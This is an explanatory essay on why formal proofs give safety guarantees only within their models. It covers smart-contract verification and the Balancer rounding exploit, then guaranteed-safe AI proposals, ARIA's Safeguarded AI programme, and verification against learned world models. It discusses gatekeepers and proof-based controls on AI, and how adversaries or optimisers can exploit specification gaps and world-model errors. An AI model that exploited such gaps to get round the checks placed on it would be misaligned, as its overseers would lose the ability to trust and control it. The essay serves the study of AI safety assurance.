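# Limits of provable safety guarantees when the environment falls outside the model

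## What a proof about a smart contract establishes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or design satisfies a stated property in every case its model allows. Engineers have used it for years on critical hardware and software because a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, while testing covers only the inputs that are run. But the proof applies only to the mathematical model, so events outside the model can still cause harm.

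How much that limit matters is an open question in AI safety, because proposals for guaranteed-safe AI would extend such proofs to systems operating in the open world. These proposals use a world model, a specification and a verifier to give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. Decentralised finance (DeFi), which consists of financial services that run as programs on public blockchains, offers some evidence. Specialist firms prove properties of these programs, anyone can inspect the transactions, and some formally verified programs have still lost money.

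### Finance run by programs

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers share and can only add to. On Ethereum and similar blockchains, the record also stores smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move assets by their own rules. When a user sends a transaction to a contract, the computers in the network all run the contract's code and update the balances. The transaction either succeeds in full or changes nothing. Most of the assets are tokens, which are themselves created by smart contracts. Developers usually cannot alter a contract after launch, so a mistake may remain while the contract holds money. Total value locked (TVL), the usual measure of the size of decentralized finance (DeFi), was $83.95 billion on 30 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *DeFi TVL Hits Lowest Since Aug. 21* (2026).

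Lending is one of the main uses of smart contracts. EconoTimes' *Aave’s Lending Markets Hold $16.36 Billion in TVL* (2026) put the active loans of Aave, the largest lending service, at $11.89 billion on 10 November. Bartoletti and Lipparini (2025), in *A theory of Lending Protocols in DeFi*, stress that such a service has no way outside the blockchain to make a borrower pay, so it relies on collateral. The borrower deposits tokens worth more than the loan. If their value falls too far, any other user may liquidate the loan, which means repaying part of the debt and taking some of the collateral at a discount. The discount has to be large enough to attract liquidators, because a smart contract cannot start a transaction on its own.

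An automated exchange holds reserves of two or more tokens and trades from them at prices that a formula sets from their relative sizes. Buying a token shrinks its reserve and raises its price. When the reserves are small, a single trade can move the price far from the price in the rest of the market, until other traders profit by moving it back. The people who supplied the reserves hold pool shares, tokens that entitle them to a proportional part of the pool and its fees. Lending pools issue similar tokens as receipts. In Bartoletti and Lipparini's account, each receipt is worth the pool's reserves plus its outstanding loans, divided by the number of receipts, so its value grows as interest accrues.

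Much of this depends on prices, and a contract can read only what is on the blockchain. An oracle is a service that supplies outside data, usually prices, to a smart contract. Werner, Perez and colleagues (2021) point out in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that nothing on the blockchain can check whether outside data are correct. Users must trust either the supplier or that its incentives favour honesty. Some contracts instead read the price from an automated exchange, so anything that can move the price there can affect the contract.

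Contracts can also call one another within a single transaction. An investment fund written as a contract might deposit in a lending pool, borrow against the deposit and trade the borrowed funds on an exchange. The same mechanism makes flash loans possible, in which a user borrows without collateral and must repay before the transaction ends. If the user doesn't repay, the whole transaction is reversed, including the loan. A designer therefore cannot assume that an attacker will be short of capital. Werner and colleagues write that the range of possible interactions is vast, which makes the security of combined contracts hard to understand.

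### Three meanings of "verified"

Developers write contracts in a readable language, most often Solidity, and a compiler translates this source code into bytecode, the low-level instructions that the network executes. According to *Formal Specification, Verification, and Synthesis* (Tripakis, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, Ethereum requires only the bytecode. A dishonest developer could therefore publish harmless source code while running different bytecode.

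Source code verification addresses only that problem. On Etherscan, a website for browsing Ethereum, the label "Verified" means the site compiled the published source and obtained the bytecode stored at the contract's address. *Verifying smart contracts*, a guide on Ethereum's own website, explains that comments and variable names do not appear in the compiled instructions, so they can mislead a reader unless a fingerprint of the original files also matches. Sourcify, another service that runs the check, warns in *What is source code verification?* that a verified contract is not necessarily safe. The published source may itself be malicious or full of bugs.

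People also use the word for code that auditors have reviewed. In an audit, specialists from outside the development company read the code for faults, often with analysis tools, and write a report. Good auditors find many faults, including kinds that nobody thought to specify. They can also miss some, and Werner and colleagues cite several audited protocols (sets of contracts that each provide one service) that later suffered serious exploits.

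Formal verification of a smart contract establishes that the code satisfies a particular set of written rules. Certora makes a prover for smart contracts, and its *Security Assessment & Formal Verification Report* (2024) for the Liquid Collective project describes the code as correct "with respect to the formal rules written by the Certora team". The report lists a manual audit as separate work. An earlier Certora report included a disclaimer that the guarantees extend only to the specification provided and that the prover checks no case outside it.

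This makes accounts of hacks easy to misread. A headline that calls a contract "verified" may correctly refer to Etherscan's label even though nobody has ever proved anything about the code. A proof about one version also doesn't automatically apply to the next. A loss can count as evidence about formal verification only after somebody establishes who proved which property of which version.

### From code to theorem

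A team verifying a smart contract first chooses whether to analyse its source code or its bytecode. Ethereum executes the bytecode, which is the reason given for analysing it on the website of Dafny (2025), a programming language designed for verification. A team that works from the source has to assume that the compiler translates it faithfully.

The code then needs a model of its execution, which describes each instruction as a mathematical function from one state of the blockchain to the next. People write these models and can make mistakes. Nethermind, an Ethereum engineering company, built one in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and ran it against an official Ethereum test suite. It passed 22,330 of 22,332 tests. This is strong evidence that the model is accurate, but it comes from testing, and every theorem about a contract in that model depends on it.

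Other models leave out detail on purpose. Bartoletti and Lipparini treat token balances as real numbers to avoid the arithmetic of rounding, although actual contracts count in indivisible units. This shortens proofs about incentives, but it also means that their theorems cannot rule out losses from rounding.

A model must also cover the contract's environment, including who calls it, with what amounts, and what other contracts return. Provers often let an unknown value be anything, a technique Certora calls "havoc". The aim is a sound overapproximation, a model that allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly more. If a property holds for every behaviour the model allows, it holds for the real system. The drawback is false alarms, where the prover reports a violation that could never occur in practice. Engineers remove these by adding assumptions, each of which narrows what the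 theorem covers.

The specification is a precise statement of the properties a system must have. A property of a single function takes the form {pre} *c* {post}, which means that if the condition *pre* holds before the code *c* runs, and *c* finishes, then *post* holds afterwards. An invariant is a property that must hold in every state the system can reach. Other properties concern progress, for example that depositors can eventually withdraw. These are easy to forget, but even a contract that refuses every withdrawal satisfies the rule that nobody may take out more than they put in.

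Finally, a prover compares the model with the specification, commonly by looking for a counterexample. The tool turns the code into a formula, adds the statement that the property fails, and uses a solver to search for values that make the combined formula true. The Ethereum guide *Formal verification of smart contracts* gives the example of a function that fails whenever its input is above 5 and below 10; a solver might return 7. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the property holds for every input. Invariants also require induction. The prover shows that the property holds at the start and that no operation can break it, so no sequence of operations can.

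Proof has an advantage over testing because a program can have too many paths to test them all. Each "if" can double the number of paths (Certora, 2022), so ten in a row may give 1,024 paths and thirty may give more than a billion. Certora sells formal verification, but the arithmetic is not in dispute. However, some provers need a skilled person to guide them, and there are some questions that provers never settle.

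When a proof does go through, the result has this form:

> Model *M* with assumptions *A* satisfies property *P*.

The theorem is that, for every execution of *M*, if *A* holds then *P* holds. This remains true even if *A* is false in the world, because the theorem only concerns what follows from *A*. Similarly, the angles of a triangle on a flat surface add up to 180 degrees. If a surveyor measures a larger sum across a continent, Euclid's theorem still holds, and the measurement shows that the Earth is not flat. Once *A* fails, the contract may or may not satisfy *P*, and the proof cannot be used to determine which.

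Practitioners who sell audits and those who sell proofs both accept this. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) warns that, for most practical systems, a property proved of an abstract model need not hold for the deployed system, and that claims of high assurance can create false confidence. That view might be expected from an audit firm that uses formal methods mainly to find bugs, but Certora, whose product is the proof, draws much the same boundary in its disclaimer. Solidity's *SMTChecker and Formal Verification*, the documentation of a prover that comes with the language, tells users that they must still check whether the specification is what they wanted.

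### A loan that follows the rule and loses money

Take a contract that lends up to 75% of the value of the collateral at the reported price. Let *q* be the number of tokens a borrower deposits, *p* the price the oracle reports and *d* the debt. A team proves that immediately after any loan

*d* ≤ 0.75 × *q* × *p*.

A borrower deposits 100 tokens, the oracle reports a price of $10 each, and the contract lends $750, which complies with the rule that the team proved. But the tokens sell for only $5 each, so selling all of them brings in $500. If the borrower doesn't repay the loan, the pool loses $250.

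The depositors needed a different inequality, *d* ≤ *q* × *s*, where *s* is the price each token would actually sell for. It follows from the proved rule only if *s* is at least 0.75 × *p*. With a reported price of $10, the 25% margin keeps the loan safe as long as the tokens sell for at least $7.50 each. Below that, each further dollar drop in the sale price costs the pool $100.

Letting the oracle's reported price *p* take any value would not have helped. The theorem would then cover a reported price of $10, five cents or a million dollars, but it would still have no bearing on the loss, because *s* does not appear in it. Bartoletti and Lipparini's model has the same limitation. It allows a loan only if the borrower's "health factor", the value of the collateral divided by the debt and multiplied by a liquidation threshold, is at least 1 afterwards. With a threshold of 0.75, the health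 factor in the example is 1,000 / 750 × 0.75, which is exactly 1. The oracle's price can be any positive number and can change by any amount. But users in the model also swap tokens at the oracle's price, so the model cannot represent a state in which the oracle reports $10 while the market pays $5. Bartoletti and Lipparini acknowledge the simplification, noting that large trades usually move prices and that a swap followed by a price update can represent this. The choice seems reasonable for a study of incentives, but a depositor worried about a faulty oracle would need another model.

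The contract also checks the limit only when it makes a loan, and afterwards interest accrues and prices move. In a worked example by Bartoletti and Lipparini, one round of interest lowers a borrower's health factor to 0.99. The borrower repays part of the debt, but a 30% rise in the price of the borrowed token then lowers the health factor to about 0.9. The proof therefore establishes only that the health factor is at least 1 just after each loan. This is not an invariant, and liquidation exists because the health factor can later fall below 1.

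### Where the loss can come from

A true proof can coexist with a loss in four places:

- Specification: a specification gap is a difference between the property that engineers proved and the property people needed.
- World model: this is the mathematical description of the system's surroundings on which a guarantee depends, and a world-model error is an assumption about those surroundings that is false or stops being true.
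- Composition: a composition failure is a failure of a combined system whose parts each meet their own specification.
- Trusted base: this comprises the compilers, runtimes, hardware and proof checkers that a proof assumes to be correct, any of which may contain a fault.

How the failure is classified depends partly on how the team wrote the theorem. If the team proved only the 75% limit at the reported price, the $250 loss comes from a specification gap. If it proved that a sale would cover the debt, on the written assumption that the tokens fetch at least three quarters of the reported price, the same loss comes from a world-model error. The depositors lose the same amount either way, but stating the assumption lets readers question it and gives a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether observations still fit the proof's assumptions, a specific condition to test.

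## Guaranteed-safe AI: the proposal and its three parts

The 75% lending rule referred only to the reported price, so proving that the rule held did not show what the collateral would sell for. Guaranteed-safe AI is an attempt to prove statements about outcomes as well. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of proposals its name and a common framework. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, and several of the group had already published their own proposals.

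Dalrymple and colleagues start from the limits of testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. But as other drivers get used to self-driving cars, they may become more aggressive around them, and the old figure may no longer hold. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of the most dangerous AI systems should have to give stronger evidence, and that this will require a mathematical model of the system's environment. The model may also contain a false assumption about other drivers, but regulators can at least read it and object.

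### The definition

The framework has three parts. The world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, the specification describes which effects are acceptable, and the verifier checks the system against both. Under Definition 3.1 of the paper, a guaranteed-safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee that these parts produce, subject to three criteria:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.
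2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
3. The world model covers "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that are relevant to the specification and, if feasible, overapproximates them.

The third criterion is the most demanding. It requires a model only of the effects relevant to the specification, but somebody has to decide in advance which effects those are. To protect the lending pool's depositors, for example, a team would have to include the price at which the collateral sells. If the team left it out, the verifier could not detect the omission.

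An appendix defines the proposal formally. A policy π chooses each action based on past observations and actions. A world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each policy and world model pair a number between 0 and 1, for example the probability that nobody is harmed. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. The same policy could score 0.9999 in one world model and 0.5 in another, and the formula does not compare *m* with the real world.

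A world model is necessary because most harm is not visible in an AI system's output. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Each order is a string of letters, and its danger depends on what the resulting molecule does in a living body. The world model therefore has to relate molecular structure to disease.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

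| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world remain implicit in the training data and the code. |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from science. |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly built with machine learning, that human experts have fully audited. |
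| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics. |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world. |

The ranking does not account for feasibility, and the top levels are hard to reach for anything useful. At Level 5, a team could prove that a program never sends the command to open a valve, but not that the tank behind the valve never overflows, because in some possible worlds rain fills it. Level 4 needs an enormous amount of computation, and even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. According to the paper, whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

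One system may therefore mix levels. For example, engineers might verify its sensors to a very high standard and use a weaker model of the people around it.

### Overapproximation, and how to model people

A small example illustrates the definition's requirement of overapproximation. Suppose a delivery cart travels through a warehouse at 1 metre per second and, when it brakes, stops within one second after covering half a metre. In the world model, people can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. A person can cover at most 2 metres while the cart is stopping, so if it starts to brake while everyone is more than 2.5 metres away, nobody can reach it before it has stopped.

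The model also allows behaviour that nobody would show, such as changing direction ten times in that second. The proof still holds, because a sound overapproximation only has to include everything that people really do. But the overapproximation makes the cart so cautious that it will hardly move in a busy aisle.

If a worker then comes round the corner on a scooter at 6 metres per second, the model no longer includes everything people do, so the theorem does not cover that worker. Whether a model is sound therefore depends on what happens in the warehouse. A team can prove that a simple model overapproximates a more detailed one, but it still has to ask whether the detailed model is sound.

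The cart's model allows for several places people might walk next but gives no probabilities for them, so the verifier has to check them all. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for modelling people. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and point out that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human abilities.

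Nondeterminism is one way to represent Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody has good grounds for assigning a probability. In Bayesian uncertainty, every possibility has one. The formal definition accommodates both because a world model may return a set of probability distributions. Suppose the cart hits a person with probability 1% if the person turns left at a junction and 0.1% if the person turns right. A modeller who is confident that 70% of people turn left gets a risk of 0.73%. One who knows only that the share is between 20% and 90% must use the worst case, 90%, and gets 0.91%. With no information about the share, the bound is 1%. As the modeller assumes less, the bounds get looser but easier to believe. Even the 1% bound holds only if people turn left or right, so it doesn't cover somebody who climbs onto the cart.

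### Eight levels of specification

The paper ranks specifications in the same way.

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. |
| 1 | A pool of human judges assesses safety from general intuitions and preferences. |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which an AI system interprets in a way nobody can inspect. |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express. |
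| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts. |
| 5 | A specification that AI assembles from parts, all of which people have audited. |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties, which take great effort to express. |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in every context. |

The rules that teams prove about smart contracts belong at Level 3. Higher levels require formalising words such as "harm", which have disputed edge cases. Developers can substitute something measurable that usually accompanies harm, but a capable system that optimises against the substitute may find situations where one occurs without the other. Specifying the behaviour of the whole system can help. For example, a collision can be defined even though nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

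*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a research plan, gives an example of a formal harm rule. There must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone comes to harm under the AI controller who would not have come to harm if the AI had done nothing. The rule is precise, and it excludes accidents that the controller had no part in. But a controller could satisfy it while letting a preventable accident happen. That may be acceptable for a system that schedules deliveries but not for one that is supposed to prevent blackouts.

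### From proofs to estimates

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system never violates the specification in any run that is possible under the world model. A weaker one is a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation, such as 1 in 10,000. The weakest guarantee that meets the definition is an estimate of that probability that approaches the correct value as the computer runs for longer.

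The paper rates verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are ordinary tests and automated searches for failures. At Levels 6 and 7, the search would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and Level 8 adds a formula for how much it has covered so far. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which includes proofs that the probability is zero, and Level 10 adds that people can read and check the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need Level 8 or above. This is stricter than their definition, which also accepts a guarantee that holds only in the limit. The stricter standard seems right for deployment, because without a known rate of convergence nobody can tell how wrong an estimate still is after a day or a year of computing.

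Proofs used to take so much expert work that this proposal would have seemed unrealistic. The plan is to have AI search for the proofs. A proof from an untrustworthy AI system can still be trusted because a checker of a few hundred lines of code can confirm each step, though the checker can't confirm that the world model is right.

### How model errors add up

One reply to the worry about wrong world models is to include the chance of error in the guarantee. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy that somebody has proved safe for *n* steps in a world model, where the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the model is right at every step, the proof covers what really happens. The probability that it is right at the first step is at least 1 − ε. If it was, the probability that it is also right at the second step is again at least 1 − ε, so the probability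 for both is at least (1 − ε)². Continuing in this way gives

P(safe for *n* steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, the limit is about 0.90 after 100 steps and 0.37 after 1,000. A controller that acts 20 times a second takes 1,000 steps in 50 seconds. The proof does not cover the remaining 0.63, though the probability of an accident may be lower than that because the policy may happen to be safe even when the model is wrong. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 0.00001.

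The derivation assumes that the error rate stays below ε regardless of what happened in earlier steps. If the team knows only that each step, taken alone, has an error probability of at most ε, the best lower bound it can prove on the probability of no errors is 1 − *n*ε, which is zero for these numbers.

Errors in the model can also add much more risk than the proven limit. Suppose a team proves that the probability of harm in the model is at most 1 in 10,000. For model errors to add no more than another 1 in 10,000 over 1,000 steps, the error per step, ε, would have to be about 1 in 10 million.

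The bound is correct, but it takes ε as given. In practice a team would estimate ε by comparing the model's predictions with observations, and that estimate, like the million-mile test, would hold only while conditions stay similar. How often the model is wrong also depends on the policy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, note that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. A model that is wrong in one random situation out of a thousand could be wrong much more often in situations that a planner or an attacker picks.

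### "The only path"

Tegmark and Omohundro, who both contributed to the framework, had made a much stronger claim a year before it appeared. They argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that mathematical proof is the only path to guaranteed control of AGI. They want powerful computers to run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Drones, laboratory machines and chip factories likewise would not carry out any action that lacked the required proof. Tegmark and Omohundro call these controls "provable contracts" and describe them as a generalisation of smart contracts, so the losses in DeFi are quite directly relevant to their proposal. They also expect that most powerful systems would be deployed as ordinary code rather than as neural networks, with AI extracting what a network had learned and rewriting it in a form that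 a prover can handle.

Tegmark and Omohundro start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies them. From this and the fact that computers have a finite number of states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. If a proof does exist, no adversary can succeed, since even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible.

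This argument is persuasive as long as "impossible" means impossible under the axioms. A team might prove that an electronic lock never opens without the right key, but if their model includes only the lock's circuits, the proof doesn't rule out someone breaking the lock open with a hammer. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this problem, and their list of open challenges includes bounding the error from modeling a physical device as a computation and proving that hardware will detect every physically possible attack. Until someone solves those problems, the guarantee covers only the mathematical description of the lock.

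The 2024 paper, which both men also co-authored, makes more modest claims. It still argues that the approach may be necessary, but it allows that there may be other routes to quantitative guarantees and recommends a mixture of methods. It also describes partial successes as valuable, such as computer chips that provably work only in permitted places.

### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has been trying to apply these ideas since 2024. The original plan by Dalrymple, then the programme's director, centred on a "gatekeeper". AI systems would help experts write a world model and a specification, and people would review every change. Another AI system would search for a proof that a proposed controller was safe under every plausible starting condition, and only controllers with such a proof would go into use. Dalrymple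 hoped to demonstrate this on a task such as balancing an electricity grid, and eventually to build an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

The programme changed direction in November 2025. ARIA had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper, and Dalrymple explained why in an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought general models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA would instead work on tools for modelling and proof, with a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure as a likely first demonstration.

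In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools. She adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, the £59 million programme is inviting proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team will attack each verified system.

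Ammann writes that as AI takes over more of the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully. She also points out that anyone who relies on a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system in question.

ARIA's plans for the world models are at an earlier stage. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes the theory teams' ultimate goal as being able to "soundly over approximate" a wide range of applications, but the teams intend to define the languages in which others will write the models. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

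### Learned world models that a verifier can handle

Outside ARIA, researchers have begun to verify systems against learned world models. They include Barrett, who co-wrote the 2024 framework. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) studied a simulated car that uses a camera to brake for a stationary obstacle. Equations describe how the car moves but not what the camera will see, so the researchers trained a small neural network to generate the camera image from the car's distance and speed and a few physical conditions, such as the lighting.

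They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For each cell, they looked for a run that ended in a crash, and if they found none, they tried to prove that none existed. The proofs let the conditions take any value within their ranges at every step, so the light may change completely 20 times a second. Real light doesn't do this, but the overapproximation is practical because it includes steady light as one case.

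Using an earlier greyscale image model, Akinwande and colleagues proved 6,536 cells safe and found crashes in the other 3,464. The best previous method had left 3,868 undecided. With their own colour model, they have so far proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498, and most of the remaining 1,825 have yet to be analysed. Many of the crashes are weak evidence about the controller, because no controller could have prevented them. With the benchmark's braking force, for example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop, so it will crash if it starts 20 metres away.

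These are substantial results for the verifier, but Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their model to the camera it replaces. The training and test images came from a simulator. Hardly any real image would match a generated one pixel for pixel, but it is enough for the car to brake as it would for some image the model can generate. Nobody has bounded how often it would fail to do so. If it failed for one image in a thousand, the formula above would reduce the guarantee for a braking run of 238 steps, about twelve seconds, to 79%.

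*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that an AI system should keep measuring during operation how far its world model can be trusted. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. Delgrange would have the verifier mark the route as uncertified until the robot has gathered more data. Doing so requires a reliable estimate of the model's error in places the robot has rarely visited, and he notes that current estimators often assume that the data stay the same or that the robot has already explored everywhere.

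## Specification gaps: the property proved was not the property needed

Delgrange's proposal deals with errors in the world model. But even with a perfect world model, a team can prove the wrong property. Such a specification gap can take four forms:

- Missing property: nobody wrote a rule about the thing that went wrong. The lending team in the earlier example had no rule about the price at which collateral would sell.
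- Property too weak: a rule concerns the right thing but also permits bad results. If a sorting program only has to put its output in order, it can return an empty list.
- Code left out of scope: the team proves the right rule, but only for part of the code that the service runs.
- Code changed after the proof: developers add or alter code and nobody runs the prover again.

A team can deal with scope and later changes by listing the files it verified and repeating the proof after every change, but it can't list the rules it hasn't thought of.

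### The Balancer loss

Balancer is an automated exchange that runs on Ethereum and several other blockchains. Its second version, Balancer v2, included Composable Stable Pools, which hold tokens that should trade at a known rate, such as ether and a token redeemable for ether. On 3 November 2025, attackers drained many of these pools. The loss was more than $100 million across nine blockchains, according to *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* by Trail of Bits, a security firm that had reviewed Balancer's code several times.

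Other counts are higher. Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) reported about $128 million on the day, citing the security firm Cyvers. The totals differ partly because other exchanges ran copies of Balancer's code. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* attributes about $113 million to Balancer itself and $16.2 million to two other exchanges, Beets and Bex. Balancer's post-mortem, as reported in AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, lists $121.1 million stolen, of which rescuers protected or recovered $45.7 million, partly by pausing the newest pools.

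The fault was in the rounding. Contracts count tokens in indivisible units, so they have to round fractions, and the usual rule is to round in the pool's favour. When a trader asked for a fixed amount of one token, Balancer's contract converted that amount using an exchange rate, then calculated how much of the other token the trader had to pay. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that the contract rounded the converted amount down when it should have rounded it up, and so charged slightly too little.

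The conversion error is always smaller than one unit, which is too little to matter when converting a billion billion units. But at an exchange rate of 1.05, 19 units convert to 19.95, which the contract rounds down to 19, an error of about 5%. A single unit of most tokens is worth far less than a cent, so the undercharging was negligible in a pool of normal size, but the attackers created conditions in which it was significant.

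### What Certora had proved

Certora worked on these pools from June to September 2022. Its report, *Stable Pool* (2022), lists af9e9eb as the last version Certora checked and three files as in scope, including the one for Composable Stable Pools. The prover found bugs, and two researchers also read the code by hand. The report describes the contracts as correct with respect to the formal rules that Balancer and Certora wrote.

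In its post-mortem, Certora names two properties that it proved:

- Supply rule: the pool shares that users hold never add up to more than the total supply of shares.
- Minting rule: the pool cannot issue new shares without a corresponding increase in its total assets.

These two rules protect depositors against anyone who tries to create pool shares from nothing, but neither limits what a trader can take out in a swap.

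Suppose a pool has issued 1,000 shares and holds tokens worth $1,000. A trader takes out $10 worth of one token and pays in $9 worth of another. Users still hold 1,000 shares, the same as the total supply, so the supply rule holds. The pool has issued no new shares, so the minting rule holds too. But the pool now has $999, and each share has lost a tenth of a cent. Trades like this could nearly empty the pool without violating either rule.

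The faulty rounding was already in the code when Certora began its verification. After the attack, Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) at OpenZeppelin, a security firm that had audited earlier parts of Balancer v2, traced the code's history. They found that the developers added the composable pools, under an earlier name, in September 2021, and that the pools already had the feature that made the rounding unsafe. That was nine months before the verification started, so a later change to the code can't explain why the proof missed the fault.

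This gap can be called either a missing property or a weak one, and the choice is partly a matter of taste. No rule covered the fairness of swaps, so a property was missing. But the minting rule can also be read as a weak form of a rule protecting the value of each share, since it protects that value only when the pool issues new shares.

### The properties named afterwards

After the attack, Certora identified two properties that would have exposed the fault:

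- Round-trip rule: a trader who swaps one token for another and then swaps back never ends up with more than they started with.
- Share-value rule: no operation by any user lowers the value of a pool share.

The trade in the example breaks the share-value rule immediately, because each share falls from $1 to $0.999. It also lets the trader break the round-trip rule, because they paid $9 for tokens worth $10 and will have $10 if they swap back at a fair price.

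The share-value rule covers more cases than the round-trip rule because it extends by induction to every sequence of operations. The round-trip rule covers only a swap out and back, so it doesn't exclude a profit from trading through three tokens in a cycle.

The share-value rule is harder to state correctly than it looks, because "value" needs a definition. For example, an exchange that keeps the product of its two reserves constant might hold 100 units each of tokens A and B, for a product of 10,000. If A rises to $2 on other exchanges while B stays at $1, a trader can take 20 units of A and pay 25 units of B. The reserves are then 80 and 125, and their product is still 10,000, as the designers intended. But at market prices, the exchange's holdings fall from $300 before the trade to $285 after it. A share-value rule written in dollars would therefore be false even for an exchange that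 works as intended.

The rule therefore has to measure value by the pool's own formula, here the product of the reserves. The specification also has to calculate that product more accurately than the contract does. If it uses the same rounded arithmetic, the error it is supposed to detect may also distort the measurement.

### Whether anyone could have known

Balancer's developers wrote in a comment beside the function that the correct rounding direction could differ between the tokens in a swap, but that they rounded every amount the same way because they expected the impact to be minimal. They added that there would be no rounding error unless other code replaced the function that supplies the conversion factor. Brener and colleagues point out that the composable pools did replace it, in order to include exchange rates. The safety of the rounding depended on an assumption stated only in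 that comment, and no tool checked whether later code satisfied it.

Trail of Bits came closer to finding the problem. In April 2021 it found several similar rounding errors in Balancer by fuzzing (running code on many random inputs) and wrote the developers a guide to rounding. That October, it reported a problem with how another type of pool used StableMath, the library that calculates the pools' prices. It gave the finding "undetermined severity" because it could not tell whether anyone could profit from the error, and recommended fuzz tests to check the rounding direction of every arithmetic operation. The firm now believes that the 2025 attackers used the same vulnerability.

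In September 2022, Trail of Bits reviewed the Composable Stable Pools, but StableMath was explicitly out of scope. OpenZeppelin had audited changes to StableMath a year earlier, shortly before the composable pools existed. Four firms reviewed Balancer v2, each with a different scope. These reviews were audits rather than proofs, but scope limits a prover's results in the same way.

In the firms' defence, few in the industry considered rounding a serious danger in 2021. The largest thefts that year came from stolen keys, faulty access controls and compromised websites. According to Trail of Bits, rounding attacks became widespread only in 2023, when one emptied the lending service Hundred Finance. The firms making these points had all reviewed Balancer and have reputations to protect. Still, Trail of Bits publicly admitted that it had reported the flaw four years earlier without establishing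 how serious it was.

It seems clear that somebody could have written down both missing properties in 2022, since neither requires any knowledge of the attack, or even of rounding. A depositor unaware of either would expect that other people's trades can't reduce their share of the pool. The teams lacked a reason to think this expectation might fail, and so a reason to spend time proving it.

Certora's work on v3, the next version of Balancer, supports this. Certora proved a round-trip rule for simplified v3 pools. The post-mortem gives no date for the proof but describes it as part of the security work on v3, which suggests that Certora had the rule before November 2025. If so, the older pools still held more than $100 million under the 2022 rules when a better rule was already available.

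### A model too coarse for the missing rule

Adding the two properties to the specification in 2022 might not have been enough. Certora says it had replaced the StableMath functions with simpler versions to make the proofs manageable, and that this can hide small rounding errors that build up over many operations.

Suppose a contract rounds a price of 19.95 down to 19, but its model uses exact arithmetic. In the model, the trader pays the full 19.95, so a round trip brings no profit. A prover would correctly report that the round-trip rule holds for the model, even though the contract violates it.

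The opposite simplification is to let the calculation return any number. This is a sound overapproximation, so it can't hide a rounding error. But it also allows trades in which the pool gives its tokens away, so the round-trip rule would fail even for a contract with perfect rounding. A team could avoid both problems by first proving the maximum size and the direction of the rounding error, then using only that fact in the larger proof. The supply rule needs none of this work because it concerns the number of shares, not prices. A model that is adequate for the properties a team chose can therefore be useless for checking a property it forgot.

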